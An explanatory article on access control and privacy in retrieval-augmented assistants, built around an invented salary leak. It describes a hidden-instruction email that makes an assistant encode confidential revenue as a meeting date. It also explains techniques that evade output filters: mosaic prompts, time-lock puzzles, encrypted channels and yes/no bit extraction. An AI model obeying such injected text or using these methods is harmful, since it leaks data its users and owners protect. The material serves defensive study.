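# Corpus curation and indexing as safety controls for retrieval systems

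## How a retrieval system finds documents and where disclosure can be stopped

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer a user's question. Companies use RAG to build chatbots that answer questions from their own files, such as contracts, policies, meeting notes and email. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, attributes the design's popularity to the fact that a language model's knowledge ends at the date when its makers collected the training data.

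The design can also expose a document to the wrong reader, because the model may repeat whatever the search program passes to it. One view is that the strongest protection comes early, from choosing which documents the system may draw on (its corpus) and who may retrieve them, and that filtering the model's answer is a weaker substitute.

In an invented example, a firm of 400 people has an assistant of this kind. An HR officer preparing the annual pay review saves a spreadsheet with one row per employee, listing name, job title, current salary and proposed rise. She means it for four directors, but does not notice that the project site where she saves it gives read access to the group "everyone except external users". Some months later Tom, an account manager who wants to know when the reviews happen, asks the assistant, "How do pay rises work for account managers?"

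### From file to answer

Long before Tom types anything, an indexing program reads the firm's file stores and converts web pages, PDFs and tables into plain text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship with the text as metadata (data about the document). Often nobody picks the files one by one. For the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft indexes each customer's files in SharePoint, its file-sharing service, without any action by the customer's administrators. It adds new files daily once two or more people can reach them through a site's settings. The list of supported file types leaves out Excel, so the salary spreadsheet example here describes a generic assistant, not Copilot.

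The program then cuts the text into chunks, the passages that the system stores and fetches as units. Microsoft suggests starting with chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about 2,000 characters, and overlapping neighbouring chunks by a quarter so that an idea split by a cut stays whole in one of them. For tables, *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a single spreadsheet row can form a chunk, with the names of its document and sheet attached. Cut this way, the pay file becomes 400 chunks, each holding one person's salary. If the HR officer typed "Confidential, directors only" above the first row, that warning ends up in a separate chunk, and the salary chunks carry it only if the program also copied it into their metadata.

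Next, a separate model computes an embedding for each chunk: a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the same model handles chunks and questions and the system fetches the *k* chunks most similar to the question. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *q* and *c*:

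cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

A simplified example shows how a search can retrieve the salary row. Suppose each text is represented by three numbers, for how much it concerns pay, job roles and catering. (Real embeddings are far longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.) Tom's question is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A colleague's row in the pay file, which holds a job title and a salary, is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The staff handbook's paragraph on pay reviews is (0.96, 0.28, 0), and a canteen notice is (0, 0.28, 0.96). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Compared with Tom's question, the salary row scores 0.96, the handbook paragraph 0.94 and the canteen notice 0.17. The salary row, which Tom should never see, therefore ranks slightly above the handbook paragraph he needs.

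The index stores the chunks, their embeddings and their metadata in searchable form. Many systems also keep a keyword index because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, term matching is better at finding exact numbers and identifiers, while embeddings catch paraphrases. The metadata may include an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups allowed to read the document. Because the index is a copy, the file store's permissions protect only the original spreadsheet, and the 400 chunks have only the protection the index gives them.

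When a user asks a question, the system ranks the chunks and takes the top few, say five. Kim et al. call this retrieval step the primary decision-making component of a RAG system, and it tends to return more than is needed. For example, the first pass of the pipeline in the "context bubble" paper favours broad coverage over precision because later steps can remove the excess.

The system then pastes the chosen chunks into the model's context, the text from which the model works, along with Tom's question and the firm's standing instructions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, stress that the context is one undifferentiated sequence, in which the model processes instructions, question and retrieved passages as the same kind of thing. The model answers that reviews take place each April and that managers propose a percentage.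 As an example, it adds that Priya, also an account manager, is going up 4% from £48,200. It discloses her salary even though Tom asked nothing improper and every component worked as designed.

### How search changes the risk when permissions stay the same

The pay file was open to the whole firm for months before Tom's question, but nobody read it because nobody knew it was there. Microsoft is right that indexing "doesn't change access permissions to content", but it does make those permissions easier to use.

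John's (2026) Fortune article, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, begins with a comedy sketch posted on 1 December 2026. A fictional employee, Brenda, asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals, and it suggests planning around the end of her job in February, citing a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". John argues that a nosy employee could always have found much of this kind of material given time, but that the hours of searching were often enough to protect it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told him that enterprise permission systems were "built on an assumption that adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". Software agents keep searching after dead ends. Bargury also said that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He gave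 no count, and Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, so this is testimony from an interested party, though the argument about friction does not depend on it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 395 people can open the pay file but should not be able to, and each has a one in a thousand chance of stumbling on it in a year. The expected number of unintended readers that year is about 0.4. If an assistant raises each person's chance to one in ten, the expected number rises to about 40, even though the ACL has not changed.

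Keyword search had already weakened this protection somewhat, but a searcher had to guess the right words. Embeddings remove much of the guessing, and the assistant can suggest terms the searcher doesn't know. In a Microsoft demonstration video, a sales employee named Adele asks Copilot for the 2025 product plans. The response links to sensitive files she was mistakenly given access to and mentions a project code-named Thunderbolt. Copilot then suggests a follow-up prompt about Thunderbolt, which leads her to detailed specifications and pricing. She could not have searched for that name before Copilot mentioned it. Tom's case goes further, because he was not looking for anyone's salary and never had to open the file.

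This problem is usually called oversharing, which means that more people can read a document than its owner intended or their work requires. Microsoft calls it one of the most common risks that organisations meet when they deploy Copilot. Some oversharing comes from a single wrong setting, as with the pay file, and some from permission drift, in which actual access slowly diverges from intended access as staff and teams change. According to Microsoft, granting access to "everyone except external users" makes a file searchable by the whole organisation at once, whereas creating a link that works for everyone in the organisation makes it searchable only for those who have opened the link. If the HR officer had created such a link instead, Tom's question would probably have been harmless.

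### Four places to stop the salary row

The firm could have stopped the disclosure by controlling which documents entered the index, what permissions were stored with each one, what the check during search let through, or what the model wrote. Each control depends on different information.

Disclosure can be stopped earliest when files are admitted to the index. If the pay file is never indexed, nobody can retrieve it, and neither the mistaken grant nor Tom's identity matters. But somebody has to recognise the file as sensitive before any question arrives, from its location, its contents or a sensitivity label (a tag such as "Confidential" that software can act on). Microsoft lets administrators exclude a whole SharePoint site from search and suggests doing so only for sensitive data such as payroll, HR or financial information. Following that advice would exclude the HR department's own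 site but miss the pay file, which is on a project site. An allow list instead excludes every site by default. Microsoft engineers described a pipeline in April 2026 in which the indexing program reads only sites that an administrator has explicitly approved, so a forgotten site stays out (Microsoft, 2026).

Darapaneni and colleagues apply data protection law to decide which documents to admit to the index. They argue that a firm usually did not collect its HR records for a purpose compatible with a general assistant. Their running example, an insurance assistant, indexes policy wordings and claims files but no personnel records. Excluding the file means that the four directors can't find it through the assistant either. It also leaves the original accessible, so Microsoft recommends hiding content from search as a short-term measure and tightening the permissions themselves as the lasting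 one.

Stored permissions let the firm index the file and still reserve it for the directors. The index needs an accurate copy of each document's ACL, in a form that it can match to user accounts. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, the documentation for a service on which developers build such indexes, explains that authorised access depends on permission metadata collected during indexing. The service can collect this automatically from SharePoint and a few other sources, but elsewhere the developer has to assemble it. For SharePoint, the service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per file, and Microsoft warns that it may not enforce entries beyond that limit. In the case of the pay file, the indexing program copies the ACL perfectly, but the ACL itself gives everyone access. To protect the file, the control would need a list of the people the HR officer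 *meant* to admit, which no file store holds.

At search time, the system checks the person asking against the stored list, because a similarity search alone takes no account of who is asking. In Azure AI Search, the application sends the user's access token, a digital proof of identity, with the query. If an assistant searches under a single account of its own, the system checks the assistant's permissions instead of the user's. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists other designs, such as a separate index for each group of users, and notes that both filters and separate indexes need authorisation information during retrieval. Some researchers try to avoid that need by transforming the embeddings themselves, so that a question matches only documents under the same access policy. A system can apply the check before or after it ranks the chunks, but Tom passes either way because he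 is a member of "everyone".

The last place to stop disclosure is in generating the answer, where the control can be an instruction ("do not reveal individual salaries"), training to refuse, or a filter that scans the output. The salary row is already in the context by this stage, so the control has to identify which passages this reader may not see and recognise their content after the model has reworded it. A filter that blocks any salary next to a name would protect Priya but also obstruct the director, who is entitled to ask, unless the firm gives the filter Tom's identity and a rule about him, which amounts to rebuilding the ACL at the end of the pipeline.

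However, such a filter does not rely on the ACL, so it could catch the pay file even if nobody has noticed the wrong setting. A scan of file contents at admission has the same advantage, and Bodea and colleagues recommend building automated detection and redaction of personal data into document intake.

### Three claims in one

The view that control belongs early bundles together three propositions that could turn out differently.

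Leaving a document out of the corpus prevents the assistant from disclosing it, almost by definition. In practice, though, a firm may not find every file it should leave out, and the contents of those files may also appear elsewhere, such as in a director's email or a slide deck.

Another is that restricting who can retrieve a document protects it from everyone else. Many people are confident of this, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, calls access control the "most fundamental and critical first line of defense". Bodea and colleagues describe the same point, the retrieval stage, as the "last line of defense" before the model writes. They add that restricting retrieval has an advantage over anonymising documents in advance, because it can keep sensitive text from the model without the same loss of usefulness. The restriction protects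 documents only as far as the permissions are right, and in Tom's case they are wrong.

The remaining proposition, that exclusion and restriction both work better than filtering the answer, is the hardest to test. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on defences for RAG, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that researchers use "protection" for different events. One experiment counts how often a system retrieves a forbidden passage, and another measures how much protected text appears in the answer. A perfect score on the first measure is no evidence about the second when the reader is entitled to retrieve the passage, as the four directors are with the pay spreadsheet. If a director asks the assistant to draft an all-staff email about the pay review, the system may properly fetch every row. Only a control on what the assistant writes, or the director's own check of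 the draft, can then keep Priya's salary from being sent to the other 399 inboxes.

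## The theoretical case for controlling the corpus, and its assumptions

Suppose the firm corrects the pay file's ACL so that only the HR officer and the four directors can read it. If the assistant then builds each answer only from documents the person asking may read, the model never receives Priya's salary when Tom asks a question, so it can't repeat the figure. This is the main argument for controlling retrieval, and it can be written as a short proof.

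Let *A*(*u*) be the documents that user *u* may read, including their contents. Given a question *q*, the system builds a context *C* from *q* and *A*(*u*) and from nothing else. The model *M* writes an answer from that context, making some random choices *r* along the way:

answer = *M*(*C*(*q*, *A*(*u*)), *r*)

Suppose Priya's salary rises from £48,200 to £60,000, or someone deletes the pay file. Both changes are outside *A*(Tom), so the context stays the same and every possible answer is exactly as likely as before. Tom therefore can't learn anything from the answers about what the pay file contains, or even whether it exists.

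The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model ignores its instructions. It also holds if a user words questions cleverly or asks thousands of them. Instructing the model not to reveal retrieved text offers no comparable guarantee. *Authorization Before Retrieval*, a January 2026 blog post, says, "If sensitive data is included in the prompt, it is already too late."

The same post describes a way to apply *A*(*u*) without checking every document. Cedar, a language for writing access rules, can evaluate a firm's rules for a known user and an unspecified document. This leaves a condition on the document, such as "the department is Sales or the label is Public". The application translates the condition into a filter on the chunks' metadata, which runs alongside the similarity search. This feature of Cedar was still experimental when the post appeared.

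### What the proof takes for granted

The ACLs define *A*(*u*), so the proof did not protect the pay file while it was open to everyone. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper that argues for strict access control in workplace AI, acknowledges that ACLs can be wrong and that somebody has to find and correct the mistakes. The assumption that permissions are correct is weaker still where a system has to guess them from the wording of a question. Liu and colleagues cite an enterprise confidentiality filter whose recall, the share of relevant cases it catches, fell to 74.35% when users did not name the project they were asking about.

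The proof also assumes that the model stays the same when the pay file changes. If the firm has trained its model on the pay file, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) depend on the salaries, and Tom may be able to extract the salaries without any retrieval.

The condition "from nothing else" can fail even when a context consists entirely of permitted text, because the search program may have used forbidden text to decide which permitted passages to pick. Caches can break the condition too. Suppose the assistant saves its answers to common questions, and a director asks on Monday how pay rises work for account managers. If Tom asks the same thing on Tuesday and receives the saved answer, he reads what the assistant wrote for the director. A shared cache can also leak information indirectly, because a quick response may reveal that somebody else has recently sent the same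 text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) treats caches shared by several customers of a model service as a side channel, which leaks information through a by-product of the system's operation. It suggests turning off sharing between users or tagging each cached entry with the customer it belongs to.

Even with all of this in place, the conclusion covers only the documents outside *A*(*u*). Tom could still work out a salary from documents he is entitled to read. The conclusion also holds only if the person who asks is the only one who reads the answer, which is often not the case in an office.

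### When other people will read the answer

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an email assistant that drafts Alice's replies and can search her mailbox and files. Bob can only send Alice emails. He emails her to suggest a meeting and asks her to pick a day. In the same message he hides, for example in white text on a white background, an instruction for the assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant searches her files, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and writes, "Sure, how about 7th May?" The date looks harmless to Alice, so she approves the draft and sends Bob the figure.

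A check on Alice's permissions would not have helped, since she may read the revenue report. Bhatt and colleagues argue that trying to recognise malicious requests is also unreliable, because Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same figure. What separates the two cases is who will receive the answer. They therefore propose that retrieved content must be open to *everyone* involved in the interaction. For a reply to Bob, the permitted set is the intersection of two people's permissions:

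permitted set = *A*(Alice) ∩ *A*(Bob)

The table applies this rule to five invented documents, with a version in which Alice copies her colleague Charlie into the reply.

| Document | Alice may read | Bob may read | Charlie may read | Reply to Bob | Reply to Bob and Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X timetable | yes | yes | yes | use | use |
| Project X contract | yes | yes | no | use | leave out |
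| Project X revenue report | yes | no | yes | leave out | leave out |
| Alice's calendar | yes | no | no | leave out | leave out |
| Bob's notes for the meeting | no | yes | no | leave out | leave out |

The earlier proof now works for Bob as well. If the revenue changed from $7 million to $9 million, the draft would be no more likely to propose 9 May, because the report never reaches the model. Adding a recipient can only shrink the permitted set. A check on the director alone lets the pay file into the director's all-staff email. With a corrected ACL, the rule would keep that file out too, provided the assistant knows the recipients before it searches. The rule can't help if somebody later forwards a message to a person not on the original list.

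The table also shows that the restriction can exclude documents the assistant needs. Bob can't read Alice's calendar, but the assistant needs it to suggest a day. Under Bhatt and colleagues' approach, if Alice reviews drafts before they go out, the assistant may ask her permission to use a document that Bob can't read. If the assistant sends email by itself, it must leave the document out. Asking also helps in the revenue case, because a request to open the revenue report to arrange a meeting looks odd, while the finished sentence about 7 May does not. But once Alice can grant exceptions, the guarantee depends on her reading the requests, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

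Bhatt and colleagues extend the rule to fine-tuning, in which a firm trains an existing model further on its own documents. A user may use the resulting model only if that user may read every document in the training set. To choose the documents and users, they draw a graph with documents on one side and people or groups on the other, and a line wherever an ACL grants access. A biclique is a set of people and documents in which every person has a line to every document, so a firm can safely train a model on a biclique's documents and give it to the biclique's people. More documents generally mean fewer users. If Alice and Charlie can read the same ten documents and Bob can read only four of them, the firm can train on all ten for Alice and Charlie (20 lines) or on those four for all three people (12 lines). Finding the biclique with the most lines is NP-complete, which means no known method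 stays fast as the graph grows, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each distinct ACL as a candidate group, collect every document that group can read, add anyone else who can read them all, and keep the result with the most lines. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data.

### Why a filter on the answer lacks this guarantee

An output filter has only the finished text to go on, and that text often lacks the information needed to decide whether to release it. If an answer to Tom includes Priya's salary, £48,200, the assistant may have taken the figure from the pay file or from a message in which Priya told Tom what she earns. Bhatt and colleagues object that data loss prevention (DLP) software, which blocks text matching a pattern or a label, can't establish whether an answer draws on material that this particular reader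 isn't allowed to see. Some systems try to track sensitive data through the model as it writes, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that these systems struggle once the model has transformed the data, for example by turning $7 million into a date.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, formalise this difficulty as theorems about filters that judge a text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, which states that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can correctly sort all the programs a model might write into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. The theorem also has little bearing on a plain sentence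 that states a salary.

Another of their theorems fits the office assistant better, because it applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible rewriting a user asks for, such as a cipher, that the user knows how to undo it, and that a disguised secret counts as a secret whenever the recipient can read it. Under these assumptions, if the filter has no information about which code the user chose, it must either block everything or allow everything. This is because, for any harmless sentence and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden sentence into the harmless one. For example, "How about 7th May?" might be a forbidden sentence in disguise, so a filter that had to rule out every such code would have to stop Alice from suggesting dates at all.

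The theorem assumes that the model can follow such instructions correctly. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made mistakes in doing so, though a model that can run code makes far fewer. The theorem also concerns a filter that examines only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say it would not apply to a filter that examined the user's input too, which might well detect Bob's instruction. Attackers can try to get round that kind of filter as well. For example, the user and the model could agree on a secret key through Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to create a shared secret while others watch. Even if the filter had access to every message, it could not decrypt the result. It could, however, refuse to release anything that looks encrypted, which would push the attacker back towards codes like Bob's, and a date carries very little information.

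An attacker can also divide a forbidden answer into harmless pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. In their example, a user asks in three separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each request may pass, and together the answers make a program for stealing passwords. In the extreme case, the filter needs to permit only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". Priya's salary of 48,200 is 1011110001001000 in binary, so Tom could learn it by asking sixteen yes-or-no questions about the digits to a model that had the pay file in its context. This attack depends on the filter judging each conversation separately and letting such questions through. The user also needs to know how the pieces fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical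 risk needs assessing case by case.

They do describe a filter with a firmer guarantee, which allows only answers that fit a list of approved templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] at [time]". Someone can check every template in advance, but the restriction makes the system much less useful. Even then, the date slot could carry Bob's code unless the system also controlled where the date came from. They mainly recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security and dividing users, tools and data into levels of trust, with filters controlling the few flows of information between levels.

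Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters on prompts and outputs. Their main theorem concerns prompts, so it bears on whether a filter could catch Bob's hidden instruction. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In a toy version, the maker chooses the primes 7 and 11 and reveals only their product, 77. The puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. A solver has to go through the whole sequence: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The maker, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut by replacing that exponent with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

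A puzzle built from very large primes and enough squarings takes too long for a fast filter to solve, but a slower and more powerful model can solve it. In the construction of Ball and colleagues, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the solution to such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted text in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. The filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

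The theorem establishes that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way, since it searches its prompts for puzzles. They defend contrived examples by pointing to a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a weakness that had seemed artificial. The theorem also requires the filter to run much faster than the model. A firm that was willing to pay could use a filter as large as the assistant, though Ball and colleagues would ask why the firm should then trust the filter more than the assistant.

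Their theorem about output filters is stronger in one way, because it covers filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, they construct another whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones. This result is less relevant to leaks, because the harm in these outputs is hidden behind a puzzle too long for any practical computer to solve, and the proof simply assumes that the text has harmful effects. Tom could not recover a salary hidden this way. A leak requires a message that the recipient can decode, as in the constructions of Glukhov and colleagues.

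Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that good judgement has to be part of the model. Limiting retrieval is also a control outside the model, but their argument doesn't apply to it because it keeps the salary out of the model's reach without having to judge any text. These impossibility results also all concern the worst case, with a determined attacker or a malicious model. Tom wasn't an attacker, and a simple filter could have caught the plain answer he got. The theorems don't predict how often real filters fail, so that has to be measured by experiment.

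### What search rankings reveal about hidden files

The guarantee for limited retrieval has a gap that researchers found long before RAG existed. In *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, Büttcher and Clarke (2005) studied computers on which several people share one search index. They required that no aspect of a search result, including the order of the files, depend on files the searcher can't read, which is the "from nothing else" condition of the proof. A common design breaks this condition by ranking all the files before removing the forbidden ones, so the forbidden files can still affect the order of the rest.

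The leak comes from the way keyword search weighs words. A rare word says more about a file than a common one, so standard formulas such as BM25 give it a higher weight. If *N* is the number of files in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word, the weight is

*w* = log(*N* / *n*)

Both counts include files that the searcher can't open. Suppose the firm's index holds 100,000 files and Tom wants to know whether anyone is writing about "Kestrel", the rumoured code name of a takeover. He creates a file that contains only the word "Kestrel", another that contains only a random string of letters, and two more that each contain only a second random string. All four files have the same length, so the differences between their scores come from the weights alone. (The full formula multiplies each weight by a constant, which cancels out below.) Tom searches for each word in turn and gets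 these scores for his own files:

- first random string, in one file: log(100,000 / 1) = 11.513
- second random string, in two files: log(100,000 / 2) = 10.820
- "Kestrel", in an unknown number of files: 7.601

Doubling the number of files that contain a word lowers its score by 0.693. "Kestrel" scores 3.912 less than the string that appears in one file. That difference equals 5.64 doublings, so "Kestrel" appears in 50 files (2 to the power 5.64). One of them is Tom's, so other people have 49 files that mention Kestrel. He has not opened any of those 49, and the search program has shown him only files he wrote.

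Hiding the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the order of results reveals similar information. Tom could write one file containing "Kestrel" and a hundred files containing a random string, then search for both words at once. The file with the rarer word ranks first, so he can narrow down the true count for "Kestrel" by varying the number of files with the random string. Büttcher and Clarke show that a user who may create 2,000 files could place a true count of 11,000 between 10,990 and 11,111. If the search system also ranks exact phrases, a user could reconstruct a hidden file word by word, by trying every possible next word until one gives a count above zero. Büttcher and Clarke note that this might take a long time.

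More than a decade later, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues found the same leak in Elasticsearch, a popular search engine, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*. They set it up with two users, Alice and Bob, who could each retrieve only their own documents. When Bob added a document containing a certain word, the score of Alice's document for that word fell, even when the query itself included the restriction to Alice's documents. Checking permissions during the search therefore does not prevent the leak if the word counts still cover the whole index.

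Live services are harder to attack because they split documents across many indexes and the scores fluctuate as other people add files. Wang and colleagues still placed a document of their own in each of 191 parts of GitHub's index, which took 104 hours. They estimated that someone who knew the first six and last four digits of a credit card number stored in a private GitHub file could find the remaining six in under a day, using 191 free accounts. They tested the method on documents they had planted. An attack that used only the order of results also worked on GitHub but failed on Orchestrate.io, which weighted words by their position in the query.

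Elastic still documents in *Security limitations* that restricting an Elasticsearch user to certain documents does not change the index-wide statistics used for scoring, and that such a user could count how many inaccessible documents contain a given term.

An assistant's user normally sees a written answer and no scores, so the leak is fainter, but RAG systems that also keep a keyword index can still have it. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that rescales keyword scores to run from 0 to 1 across the candidate passages, then takes a weighted average with the cosine similarity. In an invented example with equal weights, a search finds two passages that Tom may read. The staff handbook has a keyword score of 4 and a cosine of 0.6, and a newsletter has a keyword score of 2 and a cosine of 0.9. Their rescaled keyword scores are 1 and 0, so the handbook ranks first with a total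 of 0.80 to the newsletter's 0.45. If the candidates also include a forbidden file with a keyword score of 10, the handbook's rescaled score drops to 0.25 and its total to 0.425, below the newsletter's 0.45. If the system removes the forbidden file only after this step and passes one passage to the model, the file changes Tom's answer, which is now based on the newsletter, even though he receives none of the file's text.

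Embeddings alone should leak less, because the cosine similarity between a question and a passage depends only on those two texts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) tests a large shared index of embeddings that adds random noise to its scores. Attackers who saw only the top five results tried to detect a planted passage. Their success measure was 0.500 with one account, which is no better than guessing, and 0.539 with twenty accounts working together.

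Designers can close the keyword leak by computing the word counts from the searcher's own permitted files. Büttcher and Clarke built such a system and tested it on 528,155 documents. Its optimised version was 12 to 17% slower than removing forbidden files at the end when the searcher could read all the files, and 20 to 39% faster when the searcher could read only a tenth of them. Wang and colleagues prefer to take the counts from public text, which is simpler to run on a large service. They replaced a test collection's own word counts with those from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Search quality over 150 queries barely changed, with a mean average precision (a standard measure) of 0.17 either way. They tested only one collection of English documents, and thought program code might behave differently.

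## Experiments on where the permission check sits

The order of search results can leak a little about hidden files, but a firm has more reason to fear that the model will receive a hidden file's text and repeat it. Whether that happens depends on where the system checks the user against the document's ACL. Suppose the firm has corrected the pay file's ACL so that it names one group, Pay Review, which contains the HR officer and a second group, Directors, with the four directors in it. Companies often nest groups, and designs differ in how they handle nesting and people joining or leaving.

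### Five ways to build the check

In pre-filtering, the system searches and ranks only the chunks the user may read. Each of the 400 salary chunks has a metadata field that lists its readers, and the system filters on that field when Tom asks a question. If the field lists individual people, the indexing program has to expand the Pay Review group into its five members, and it must rewrite all 400 chunks when a fifth director joins. If the field lists the group instead, the chunks can stay as they are, but the system has to find every group the user belongs to, directly or through another group, for each question. If the file's own ACL changes, the indexing program must rewrite the chunks in both cases.

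Post-filtering ranks chunks before it checks permissions. The system takes, say, the 20 best matches from the whole index, looks up the permissions for each, and drops the ones the user may not read before it builds the context. The index needs only a document identifier on each chunk, and the permission rule can be as complex as the firm likes because ordinary program code evaluates it. Darapaneni and colleagues call this the easiest design to build and the weakest. The store returns forbidden chunks along with permitted ones, and only the filter keeps them out of the model's context.

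A firm can also build a separate index for each group and send Tom's questions only to the indexes he may open. Darapaneni and colleagues rate this as the strongest form of isolation. It also stops the keyword leak between departments, because each index has its own word counts. But a document that both HR and Sales need must either be stored twice or go into a third index that both can search. With an index for every combination, ten groups could need up to 1,023. Changing a document's permissions means moving its chunks between indexes. Results from different indexes are also hard to merge, because keyword scores based on different word counts aren't comparable.

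Row-level security enforces permissions inside the database. In the PostgreSQL database, an administrator can attach a policy to the table of chunks, for example that a row is visible only if the current user belongs to a group on its document's ACL. The database adds that condition to every query, even if the programmer forgot about permissions. A policy can follow nested groups through a membership table, so a change to that table takes effect on the next query. The application still has to identify the user to the database. If it connects through a shared account and passes a director's name instead of Tom's, the database gives Tom the director's rights. By default, PostgreSQL also exempts the table's owner from the policy, so the policy doesn't restrict an application that connects as the owner.

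The last design keeps permissions in a dedicated service, such as the open-source OpenFGA, which the assistant calls for each question. OpenFGA stores relationships like "Directors belongs to Pay Review" and "Pay Review may view the pay file", and follows the chain to decide whether a director may read the file. Nested groups need no special treatment, and a change applies from the next call unless the assistant caches old replies. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes two ways to use the service. The assistant can check each candidate that the search returns, or it can request the full list of documents the user may read and keep only the candidates on that list. A developer could also give the list to the search engine as a pre-filter, though this becomes unwieldy for a user who may read 50,000 documents. OpenFGA recommends post-filtering, which means checking permissions after retrieval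 and before the documents reach the model.

Firms can combine these designs. In Darapaneni and colleagues' insurance example, an officer may read claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. The insurer filters by metadata, then applies a post-filter, and keeps its most restricted documents in a separate index. The second filter helps if the first one has a bug, but not if both read the same mistaken ACL.

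### How many results survive a late filter

Post-filtering can leave the user with too little. Suppose a user may read a share *p* of the chunks, and permission has nothing to do with relevance. Among the *n* best matches, the average number she may read is *np*, and the chance that she may read none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a user is allowed to read 5% of the chunks and the system fetches 20 before checking permissions, one of the 20 would be readable on average. But 36% of the user's questions (0.95²⁰) would reach the model with no documents. If the assistant needs five readable chunks, it would get them for about one question in 390.

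The system must fetch many extra candidates to reliably find five that the user can read. If the user can read 5% of chunks, a hundred candidates contain five readable ones on average, but 44% of the time they contain fewer. The system has to fetch about 180 to find five in 95% of cases. It can fetch in batches and stop once it has enough, so the number it fetches depends on how much the user can read. A director may need one batch, while a temporary worker who can read one chunk in a thousand needs about 5,000 candidates on average.

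In practice, relevance and permission are related. This sometimes helps users, since people tend to ask about their own work, but it works against Tom. In the earlier example, an account manager's row in the pay file ranked just above the handbook paragraph. If the firm has 30 account managers with similar rows, those rows take the first 30 places. A post-filter that fetches 20 candidates removes all of them, and Tom gets nothing, even though the handbook paragraph in 31st place answers his question and he is allowed to read it. He might also guess from the empty reply that the firm has files on the subject that he can't see.

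In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) give a similar warning about systems shared by several tenants (customers or business units with their own documents). They say that filtering after retrieval still keeps one tenant's text from another, but that the search finds fewer relevant passages in a large collection because other tenants' documents take up many of the top results.

### What reaches the model

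The largest experiment on these designs tests an assistant's memory of conversations, but the same logic applies to files. Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, generated 10,000 artificial histories in which an assistant talks with its owner and with other people, alone and in groups. Each remembered fact carries a list of the people present when it came up, which works as an ACL. The assistant may use a fact only if everyone in the current conversation is on one of the fact's authorised lists. This is a version of the rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed for Alice's email.

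Sibo Liu compared six designs that all ranked facts by keywords and gave the model the top five. One had no permission check. Another kept a separate memory for each conversation. A third, the post-filter, ranked 20 facts and then dropped the forbidden ones. A fourth kept a list of the facts each person could read and admitted only facts that were on the lists of everyone present. The last two checked permissions before ranking, one in an ordinary database and the other in a graph of relationships. Recall here is the share of relevant, permitted facts that reached the top five, averaged over six questions in histories with eight distractors (similar facts about other people).

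| Design | Contexts with a forbidden fact | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 82,266 of 100,000 | 0.674 |
| Separate memory per conversation | 0 of 60,000 | 0.740 |
| Post-filter | 0 of 60,000 | 0.972 |
| List of readable facts per person | 0 of 60,000 | 0.972 |
| Check before ranking, ordinary database | 0 of 100,000 | 0.972 |
| Check before ranking, graph | 0 of 100,000 | 0.972 |

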